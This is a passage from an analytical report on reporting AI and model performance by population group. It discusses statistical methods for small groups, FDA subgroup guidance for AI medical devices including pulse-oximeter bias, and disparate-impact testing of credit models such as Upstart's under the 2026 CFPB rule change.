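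The simplest remedy is to widen all twenty intervals until there is a 95% chance that they all contain their group's true rate. With 100 judgements per group, each interval grows from 9.6 points either side of the score to 14.8. If the lowest group scored 51%, the report would put its true rate between about 36% and 66%. That range reflects the uncertainty correctly, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

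In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately add randomness when choosing which group a report singles out, which allows shorter intervals than earlier methods. The chosen group may then not be the one with the most extreme score, and a company would struggle to explain that to a journalist.

Rankings become less precise too. *csranks* (2024), a paper on software for ranking with uncertainty, lists twelve countries that could belong in the true top five for mathematics on PISA, the international school test. A report on language models might similarly have to list eight languages that could be the worst served.

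A regulator could avoid ranking groups by setting a tolerance and identifying those that fall short by more than that. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates such an audit with 1,000 observations divided among 26 groups, or about 38 each. Two of the four methods it compares flagged acceptable groups much too often. A rule would therefore have to specify the method as well as the tolerance.

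### Borrowing from other groups

Pooling uses the other groups' results to steady the estimate for a small one. In its basic form, the reported figure is

$$\gamma \times \text{own result} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{average of all groups}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates between groups and $d$ is the squared standard error of the group's own result. Suppose a group scores 50%, the average is 60%, and true rates typically differ from the average by 3 points. With 100 judgements, $\gamma$ is $9/(9+25)$, or 0.26, and the reported figure is 57.4%. With 1,500 judgements it is 51.6%.

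In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), Kawano, Li and Parker tested a more elaborate version on PRISM's satisfaction ratings. They estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type from a tenth of the ratings, about 108 per combination. For the least precise quarter of these estimates, the average interval shrank from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale.

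Most of that gain probably came from extra information, such as the length of an answer and another model's guess at the user's rating. In a second test, on benchmark questions, pooling alone barely helped. The groups were models and types of conversation, so pooling may work less well for demographic groups. Pooling also cannot correct a biased sample. When Kawano and colleagues made user-rejected answers about twice as likely to enter the sample, collecting more ratings did not remove the error.

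Other researchers have pooled results for much smaller groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) combines data from several clients who use the same model, which would suit a regulator that collects reports from many deployers.

Pooling makes a group's figure much harder to interpret, because the figure depends partly on other groups' results and can rise without any change in its own members' results. Pooling is also least reliable for the groups that a report is meant to find. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that pooled intervals can contain the true value 95% of the time on average but much less often for a group far from the rest. If the true rate for the group in the example were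 50%, a reported rate of 57.4% would hide most of its disadvantage.

The form of the pooling model also matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which studies how age, ethnicity and politics affect users' rankings, adds a separate adjustment for each trait to an LLM's overall score. This method makes good use of the study's 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group, but it cannot detect a preference that exists only among, say, older Hispanic voters. A report that uses pooling should print the unpooled result and the number of people beside the pooled result.

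### Naming the groups in advance

Medical researchers face the same problem when they search a trial for patients whom a drug harmed. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that the search exaggerates the effect in whichever group it finds. Naming the groups before looking at the data avoids this and requires only familiar statistics, but the report will miss any badly served group that nobody thought to list.

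Even with a fixed list, picking the lowest of twenty groups is still picking an extreme, so the regulator would also have to name the comparisons in advance, such as Khmer against English, or keep the list short. It could let firms search one year's data freely for badly served groups, then require a new sample from any group they found. The figure from the new sample would not have the same exaggeration, but it would arrive a year later and might describe a newer model.

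Some listed groups will still be too small to judge. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) would label a group "unresolved" when the data cannot confirm a shortfall. In its simulations, the test detected a true 15-point shortfall in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw difference, its uncertainty interval, the group's size and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. This would give readers a longer table with fewer firm conclusions, and a firm could avoid finding shortfalls by keeping its samples small.

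## Subgroup results for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including AI software that reads scans or heart traces. It already asks some companies for results by population group and can examine them before a product goes on sale. These results measure how accurately a device works for each group of patients, which the FDA calls subgroup performance. They do not measure alignment quality. Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a better test, so a regulator can judge these figures more easily than most chatbot scores.

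### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of this light, and the device can read too high in people with dark skin. A nurse may then see a reassuring number for a patient who needs oxygen.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with laboratory tests of their arterial blood. It looked at oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, which would not normally cause much alarm. At one hospital, the blood test showed a dangerously low true oxygen level, below 88%, in 11.7% of these cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The combined rate was 5.3%, much closer to the rate for White patients because they supplied nearly four-fifths of the measurements.

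The study compared races rather than skin tones, so it measured the effect of pigment only indirectly. A direct test would record each person's skin tone.

Makers of pulse oximeters had taken some account of dark skin. The FDA's 2013 guidance advised them to include at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of participants if that was more, in tests that might have only ten people. Testing two people gives very little information about how often a device will miss low oxygen in a whole group. A reporting rule that required only that each group be present in the test data would have the same weakness.

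In January 2025 the FDA proposed new advice on how makers should test and label oximeters, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation, according to the official notice reproduced by Justia (2025). Almost six years after the study, this advice on testing for a known fault is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", with no commitment to publish it that year. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalising it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

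### What is binding and what is advice

The proposals for AI are in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document from the same week. It covers topics from training data to cybersecurity. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

The draft also cites some binding duties. Makers must validate that a device meets users' needs and its intended uses, and they must report deaths and serious injuries. For most authorisations, regulations also require a public summary of the evidence. Makers must submit plans for recruiting diverse participants for studies of certain devices. But the draft cites no rule that requires every maker to produce results by race, sex or age.

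Makers still have reason to follow the recommendations because most AI devices need the FDA's permission before sale, and its reviewers can ask for more information. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, but that older device may itself have worked less well for some patients.

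The FDA's AI guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The agency had put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, for documents it would publish if resources allowed, and then moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027. Michelle Tarver, who runs the agency's device centre, said in April that staff were working through comments on the draft, MedTech Dive (2026) reported. She also said that all AI algorithms are "required" to be trained on data that reflect the intended patients. The draft only recommends representative data, so a device maker could reasonably be unsure what the agency will require.

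### Subgroups and test data

The FDA wants subgroup results because a device that performs well on average may still be unsafe for one group. If the results show this, the agency can limit which patients the maker may offer the device to, rather than having to choose between full approval and refusal.

Its list of subgroups covers sex, age, race and ethnicity, but also the severity of the disease, the hospital, the equipment and, where relevant, the user's skill. The non-demographic factors matter because a model can learn to recognise a scanner instead of a disease. If two ethnic groups mostly attend different hospitals, an error caused by one hospital's scanner will look like an ethnic difference. Results reported only by race or ethnicity would reveal the gap but could lead the maker to the wrong remedy.

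The FDA also recommends that developers have no access to the test data, and that it come from different hospitals than the training data did. It says that one hospital is generally not enough, and that at least three in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. It recommends that makers using foreign data explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States, and that makers without demographic data explain why they lack it and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

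The draft is much less demanding about the number of patients. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the maker claims a particular level of performance for that subgroup. Otherwise, the maker should include "reasonable numbers". This avoids the very large samples needed to compare many groups, but it also gives makers a reason not to make claims about subgroups. A maker that claims nothing about older women can test so few of them that even a serious fault would be hard to detect.

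An appendix covers devices that automatically reject poor-quality images, which may include many of the difficult cases. Suppose an app for detecting a skin disease has a sensitivity of 90% in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, meaning that it detects 90% of those who have the disease. This figure counts only accepted images, and the app rejects 2% of images from light-skinned patients and 15% from dark-skinned patients. The FDA recommends a worst-case check that treats every rejected case as a failure. Sensitivity then falls to 88.2% for light-skinned patients and 76.5% for dark-skinned patients.

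### The sample summary

The draft includes a sample public summary for an invented product that screens for "Disease X" from a ten-second heart trace. The product is tested on 25,000 patients in five health systems, 5,000 of whom have the disease according to a heart ultrasound. Overall sensitivity is 84%. The summary gives results by race, age, recording machine and hospital, but not by sex or ethnicity, although both are on the FDA's list.

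The FDA left the uncertainty intervals for the subgroups blank because the data are fictitious, but it tells real makers to include them. The table below gives estimated intervals for the racial subgroups. Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the disease, so the estimates assume that a fifth of each group has it, as in the whole sample.

| Group | Patients | With the disease | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% margin, in points |
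|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | ±1.1 |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | ±2.8 |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% | ±4.1 |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% | ±5.9 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | ±9.4 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | ±18.7 |

Even in a study of 25,000 patients, chance could explain the difference between White patients and any other group. The study is large enough to rule out a big shortfall for Black patients, but it included only 15 Pacific Islanders with the disease, which is too few to rule one out for them.

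The invented study also sets a pass mark of 75% for the lower end of the interval for sensitivity. The device passes easily overall. If the FDA applied the same test to each race, the device would fail for the two smallest groups, with lower ends of about 72% and 65%, even though its measured sensitivity for them is close to everyone else's. Testing every group this way would partly measure how many people the maker had recruited. That is useful if the aim is to make firms recruit more people, but such a failure would not be evidence of bias.

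The sample ends with a model card, a summary in a standard format for doctors and other users. Model cards are optional, and the FDA says its example is not a template. The card gives only the overall results, so a doctor who read nothing else would not see the subgroup tables. It includes a warning that performance may be uncertain for people under 40, who made up 10% of participants (2,500 people in the test), but no such warning about the 75 Pacific Islanders. A better card would give the result and the number of people for every subgroup, or at least name the groups that were too small to assess.

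### What the public can see

Real summaries have contained much less than the sample. Researchers read the public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 660 (95.5%) did not describe the demographics of the people in the study. Only 60 gave separate results for any subgroup. Of these, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

The tests were often small too. Fewer than half of the summaries stated a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. A study of 300 people with the racial mix of the FDA's example would include about 41 Black patients and one Pacific Islander. With so few patients in some groups, a table of results by race would satisfy a reporting rule but give readers little information.

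These devices came before the 2025 draft, so the figures cannot show whether makers follow it. The FDA's older, more general guidance already covered reporting device results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but most makers of AI devices published no such results.

An August 2026 census of devices authorised up to December 2025 looked for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time under a publicly filed plan. Researchers led by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found such trials for 34 of 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, according to *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a report in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie. Twelve devices had posted results, and three had trials that measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

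The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested, because many makers test software on existing scans and records, as in the FDA's own example, without registering a trial. The registered trials should be among the best public evidence, but the researchers found that 62% of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses.

The trials also almost always excluded children, and often excluded people who did not speak English. Forty-two percent of cardiovascular trials and a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant people, though the radiology figure may refer to a single trial, since only three radiology devices had a trial. Later analysis cannot produce results for a group that the trial excluded. Regulators should therefore ask firms to list the groups they excluded and report results for those they included.

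A maker's full application to the FDA can contain subgroup analyses that never reach the public summary. In its draft guidance, the FDA tells makers to include these analyses in the application and to remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the summary. It recommends that the summary give the demographics of the training and test data but doesn't explicitly mention results by subgroup, though the sample summary includes them. When a public summary lacks these results, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA has them or the maker never calculated them.

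The MIT group similarly says that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". It cites manufacturers' reports and the FDA's adverse-event database as sources that clinicians cannot read. In fact, anyone can search the database, and researchers used it to find 489 reported events for 36 of the 691 devices. But such reports describe individual incidents, so they are a poor way to discover that a device misses a disease slightly more often in one group.

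Private filing lets the regulator refuse a device or limit its use, but it does not help a hospital with many elderly Chinese patients choose between two devices that the FDA has cleared. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, advises buyers to ask the vendor whether the test population resembles theirs and who was excluded. A large hospital can insist on an answer, but a small clinic may not be able to. For language models, the regulator would do better to require a table of group results in the public part of the report and keep only the underlying personal data private.

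### How far the comparison with language models goes

An AI medical device has a defined use, so its maker knows which patients to include in the test. The hypothetical product, for example, screens adults for one disease from one kind of heart trace. People use chatbots for many different tasks, so a regulator would have to choose a few to represent the rest, and a model that was fair on those might be unfair on others.

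The device also has a right answer to be compared with, such as the ultrasound scan, whereas only some questions to chatbots have one.

But the reference measurements used to test a medical device can be biased. Suppose a company trained software to predict low blood oxygen and treated oximeter readings as correct. The software could match those readings equally well for Black and White patients, yet miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients. The same problem can arise when another language model grades a chatbot's answers and makes more mistakes in some languages.

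The biggest legal difference is that the FDA reviews devices before sale and can hold up a product until it sees the figures. A rule that only required chatbot companies to publish results would have to rely on penalties afterwards. The FDA's system also assumes that a device stays largely the same once it is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, makers can get some future changes approved in advance if they describe the changes and how they will assess them. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could similarly name the group tests it will repeat for each update.

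Several of the FDA's recommendations would transfer with little change:

- A chatbot's refusals resemble the images that a device rejects. A firm should report them for each language and also give a worst-case score that counts every unjustified refusal as a failure.
- Test questions should come from people and places that did not supply the training data, because a model may do well on familiar wording.
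- If a model performs badly in Khmer, the firm could stop claiming to support Khmer. This is the equivalent of narrowing a device's intended patients. It is more honest than an average that includes Khmer, though it leaves Khmer speakers without a service.

The FDA is only beginning to work out how to review generative AI, which produces text or images. It appeared not to have authorised any generative device by June 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess these devices' risks and evaluate them before and after sale. The paper contains 26 questions, some of them about judging a device by its competencies before sale, but it is not guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. If judging by competencies works for a medical chatbot, it would be a better precedent for language models than a heart-trace classifier is. However, the FDA's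 powers over software cover only products that meet the legal definition of a device, so they would not extend to most uses of a general chatbot.

### Would subgroup trials delay useful devices?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the discussion paper, warned that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, was writing about generative devices in general, but its argument also applies to subgroup trials. Recruiting enough people from small groups takes time, and the Chamber expects generative devices to improve care in underserved communities, so waiting for perfect subgroup data could harm some of the people the data would protect.

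Some in the industry want to skip the review for certain radiology detection software. In 2026, the FDA rejected a petition to exempt this software from part of the 510(k) process, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. Without the 510(k) review, the agency would lose its best opportunity to ask for subgroup results before patients depend on a device.

The MIT researchers reply that they do not want to slow innovation but to "make it count". They propose spreading the work over three stages:

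1. Before clearance, the maker would test the device on existing data from diverse patients and would have to report their demographics.
2. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work. Almost three-quarters of today's registered trials are smaller than that.
3. After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring their health outcomes and analysing subgroups named in advance.

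This is a sensible answer to the complaint about delay, because the largest trial takes place while patients are already using the device. It is less convincing as a way to find differences between groups. With the racial mix and disease rate in the FDA's example, a trial of 2,000 people would include about 54 Black patients with the disease. The estimate of the device's sensitivity for those patients would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily miss a moderate shortfall. To detect one, the maker would have to recruit extra patients from smaller groups or combine results from several trials.

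Pulse oximeters show how too little testing can harm patients. Hospitals relied on readings that missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The delay worth accepting for more testing depends on how much harm an error can do. A trial suited to an oximeter would be hard to justify for a tool that sorts appointment requests.

Delay is a much weaker objection to disclosure. If a maker has already calculated subgroup results for its application, publishing them with their intervals and sample sizes requires no new patients and should add very little time.

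## Group testing of credit models in the United States

American lenders began testing their credit models for differences between groups because a model that rejected too many applicants from one group could make them lose a lawsuit. Outside the mortgage market, they have rarely had to publish the results. Makers of medical devices, by comparison, test their products on subgroups partly because the FDA may ask for the results before it allows sales.

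Group tests of credit models measure who gets a loan and at what price, not alignment quality. But a rule on language models would raise two problems that lenders have already had to work out: how much accuracy to give up to narrow a gap between groups, and how to measure a gap when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

### Discrimination without intent

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. In 1977 it stated in them that Congress had intended an "effects test" (also called disparate impact) for credit, like the one the Supreme Court had applied to employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

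Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, is a separate violation. It includes using race as an input to a credit model or using an input that is predictive mainly because it stands in for race.

There are three questions to ask about a model's disparate impact, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports by a law firm that monitored one lender:

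1. Does the model cause disproportionately bad results for a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If so, would a less discriminatory model also serve that need?

In court, the lender has to show that the model serves a business need, and the people suing have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Any reasonably accurate credit model will probably pass the business-need test, so the test for an alternative usually matters most.

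Lenders commonly answer the first question with the impact ratio. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. That is below both the 0.8 threshold in American employment guidance and the 0.9 threshold that many financial institutions use internally, according to Relman Colfax's second report (2021). New York City requires employers to publish the same ratio for some hiring software. For interest rates, Relman Colfax divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants, and investigated any result above 0.30.

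Relman Colfax did not adjust these figures for income or credit history. A lender may have a good reason to use credit history, but another way of using it might predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer people. Adjusting for credit history at the start would hide that possibility. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for a better model, but it does not prove discrimination.

The impact ratio would work poorly for chatbots. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 98% of English questions and 90% of Khmer ones. The ratio is 0.92, which passes even the stricter threshold, although Khmer speakers get unacceptable answers five times as often. A regulator would do better to compare failure rates.

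The ratio also covers only people who apply. A lender that advertises only to people it expects to approve can report a good ratio while excluding others before they apply, so Relman Colfax wants lenders to test their marketing too. A chatbot firm that surveyed only its regular users would similarly miss people who had given up on its chatbot.

### The search for a fairer model at Upstart

Upstart runs an online lending platform. Its model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or repay early, and a pricing program turns the prediction into an interest rate. Upstart turns the applicant down if that rate is higher than every eligible lender's maximum.

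The model also uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. In December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor.

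The monitor found no good evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, sex or age, though it could not check the combinations of inputs the model forms internally. Approval rates still differed, with the impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90 in early 2021 and early 2022 and the ratio for every other assessed group above that level. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

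The monitor's team looked for an alternative by retraining the model many times with different inputs and settings. They sought versions that narrowed the gap without losing much accuracy, and ruled out any that created a significant new gap for another group.

The 0.90 threshold also allowed for trade-offs between groups. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group's ratio worse would forbid that change, but the threshold would let a lender make it because the ratio for women would remain far above 0.90. A regulator that set targets for twenty groups of chatbot users would need a similar allowance, since almost any improvement for one group will make results slightly worse for another.

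Relman Colfax's third report (2022) compares two alternatives with Upstart's existing model. The error figures use Upstart's own measure, whose details are confidential.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher, but apparently still below 0.90 | At least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
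| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have directly increased its revenue. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the expected loss, and Upstart argued that they would take their money elsewhere if its predictions became less accurate. The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor knew they were not and suspected that the model overestimated defaults, so the true loss could be smaller.

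### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

The monitor would have accepted Model 2 and rejected Model 4. It reasoned that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform after launch, and that Upstart was willing to use its existing model despite a margin of uncertainty of about 10 points of error. The monitor concluded that an alternative whose average error fell within that margin should serve the business as well as the existing model.

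Upstart compared the two models on the same loans and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. Suppose the error of both models rises and falls by 10 points from one batch of loans to the next, but the alternative model's error is always 5 points higher. Upstart's method would detect the 5-point difference, while the monitor's would treat it as part of the normal variation.

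Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the difference matters to the business. To test that, the monitor trained a simpler model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans. This supports the monitor's view that small differences found during development may not last. However, the monitor had used data that included the later period to decide which inputs to remove, which may have helped the alternative.

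Another weakness of the monitor's standard is that its margin depends on how much testing a firm does. Using fifteen test splits instead of five would have shrunk the margin from about 10 points to about 5, which the monitor thought too narrow. A firm could therefore reject more alternatives by testing more. Some lenders instead set a fixed limit, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure, and apply it to every change they make to a model. A fixed limit is easier to defend, because a lender that accepts such a fall as a model ages cannot easily reject the same fall in a model that would help Black applicants.

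Upstart rejected this recommendation from the monitor but adopted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. According to a joint statement published by Upstart, the company offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate its claimed benefits. Because of the cost, Upstart also planned to use its newest technique for reducing gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80.

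In its final report, the monitor warned that lenders will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model's performance exactly, which would make elaborate testing "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer version will usually score slightly worse. A language-model developer could face the same dispute if improving its model's Khmer answers slightly lowered its score on an English benchmark. If a regulator wants reports to lead to changes, it has to say how large a loss in performance is acceptable.

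Even this unusually open arrangement revealed little to the public. The monitor reported that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but did not give the exact figure, and it withheld many other results as commercially sensitive. Upstart also replaced its model before the monitor had finished testing the alternatives, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions. The governments' joint tests of language models had the same problem.

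### Guessing who the applicants are

Regulation B generally bars lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. The ban makes it harder to discriminate on purpose, but also to detect when a model discriminates by accident. Lenders therefore infer applicants' group membership when they test their models.

For race, the usual method combines an applicant's surname and address:

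$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{group})$$

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. Multiplying them assumes that, within a group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to one in every 10,000 Black Americans and four in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the district gives a ratio of $0.5 \times 1$ to $0.5 \times 4$, so the applicant has a 20% chance of being Black and an 80% chance of being White. Relman Colfax's team would count this person as 0.2 of a Black applicant and 0.8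 of a White one. Other testers assign each person to a single group when the probability passes a cutoff, such as 80%.

The team inferred sex from first names, with an 80% cutoff, and took age from applicants' dates of birth. It did not test results for American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, who are among the smallest groups, because inference is too unreliable for them.

Errors in the labels can make a gap look smaller. Take the lender that approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White ones, and suppose that a fifth of the people labelled Black are really White and 5% of those labelled White are really Black. If the errors are otherwise random, the measured approval rates are

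$$0.8 \times 45 + 0.2 \times 60 = 48\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 45 = 59.25\%$$

The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so the lender passes the 80% rule because of labelling mistakes.

Errors can also make a gap look larger. Suppose 60% of White applicants are approved, along with 40% of Black applicants in mostly Black districts and 50% of those elsewhere, and that half of the Black applicants live in each kind of area. If the method classifies only the first half as Black and counts the rest as White, and they are too few to change the White rate much, the measured ratio of Black to White approval rates is about 0.67 instead of 0.75. A regulator could not correct for this without knowing which people the method had misclassified.

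A chatbot maker often has less information than a lender for inferring which group a user belongs to. Many users give no real surname or address, and American surname tables are little help in classifying a user in Kenya. The maker could try to infer the group from how people write, but writing style may itself affect the model's answers. If the maker identified Black Americans by their use of African American English, it would count those whose dialect the model may handle worst and miss Black users who write in standard English, so the results would not represent Black users as a whole.

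Inferring group membership for millions of users would also create the surveillance risk that Raman and colleagues describe. A safer method is to recruit volunteers who state their own traits, to record their ratings, and to keep the traits out of the product. EU law allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias.

### What mortgage disclosure changed

Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public can see data on individual loans with the names removed. Applicants generally state their own group, so researchers don't have to guess.

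Public mortgage data have helped outsiders start investigations. In 1988, an Atlanta newspaper used them to show that local banks lent far more in White neighbourhoods than in Black ones with similar incomes. The Justice Department then investigated a local lender, Decatur Federal, and settled with it in 1992.

After lenders began reporting applicants' race, the data showed that they turned down Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than White ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit history, so the data alone could not settle whether race affected their decisions. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information from lenders and found that race still made a difference, though a much smaller one. The raw gap was large enough to justify an inquiry but greatly overstated the effect of race. Similarly, a low published chatbot score for one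 group would probably prompt a closer study of its cause.

It is harder to say whether disclosure made lending fairer. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), cites evidence that in 2023 lenders still denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. The homeownership gap between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. These differences persisted despite decades of published data, but they might have been larger without the data.

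One industry group complained to the federal consumer finance regulator that the agency had used disparate impact enforcement to push independent mortgage banks into opening branches and lending more to particular groups. If that is true, the banks were responding to the threat of a penalty as well as to publicity. Mortgage lenders have faced both for so long that the effect of publication alone cannot be determined from their record.

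Relman Colfax and the parties to the Upstart agreement wanted similar public data for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. The government has since scaled back its plans even for small-business loans, which were the next type due for public reporting. On 1 May 2026, it published changes to which lenders and loans the reporting scheme covers, what data it includes and when lenders must comply, according to congress.wiki's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

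### The removal of disparate impact in 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, proposed removing the effects test from the regulation. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the Bureau's proposals, but it adopted the proposals on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

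CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the wording of the Act to conclude that it does not cover disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, and explained that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. The Bureau finds no such language in the credit law, which forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Federal Reserve had reached the opposite conclusion from congressional committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to outweigh the text.

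The Bureau also feared that lenders, to avoid liability, would consider race when designing their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent, and that uncertainty about effects on each group would deter them from trying cheaper or better methods. It raised doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional for some groups but did not decide the question.

Opponents read the same text differently. They note that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*. The Act also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. One federal appeals court has held that the Act covers disparate impact, while others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never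 ruled on the question. The law seems unsettled, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

The Bureau's practical case is weaker. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the Bureau expects lenders to save money on compliance but lacks the data to estimate how much. The Bureau also accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit. Opponents say the Bureau gave no examples of lenders using race to avoid disparate-impact liability.

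Two groups of plaintiffs have sued over the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that test credit models sued first, in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the Bureau did not properly analyse the rule's costs or answer comments, and that the Bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The litigation was still "ongoing" that day, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

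Some of the people behind the Upstart reports have a stake in the outcome of the litigation. Relman Colfax represents plaintiffs in the first case, and BLDS, one of the companies suing, worked on the monitor's team. Their view of what the law requires is also the view of one side in the litigation, though their stake does not make their measurements of Upstart's model wrong.

### What testing is for without federal liability

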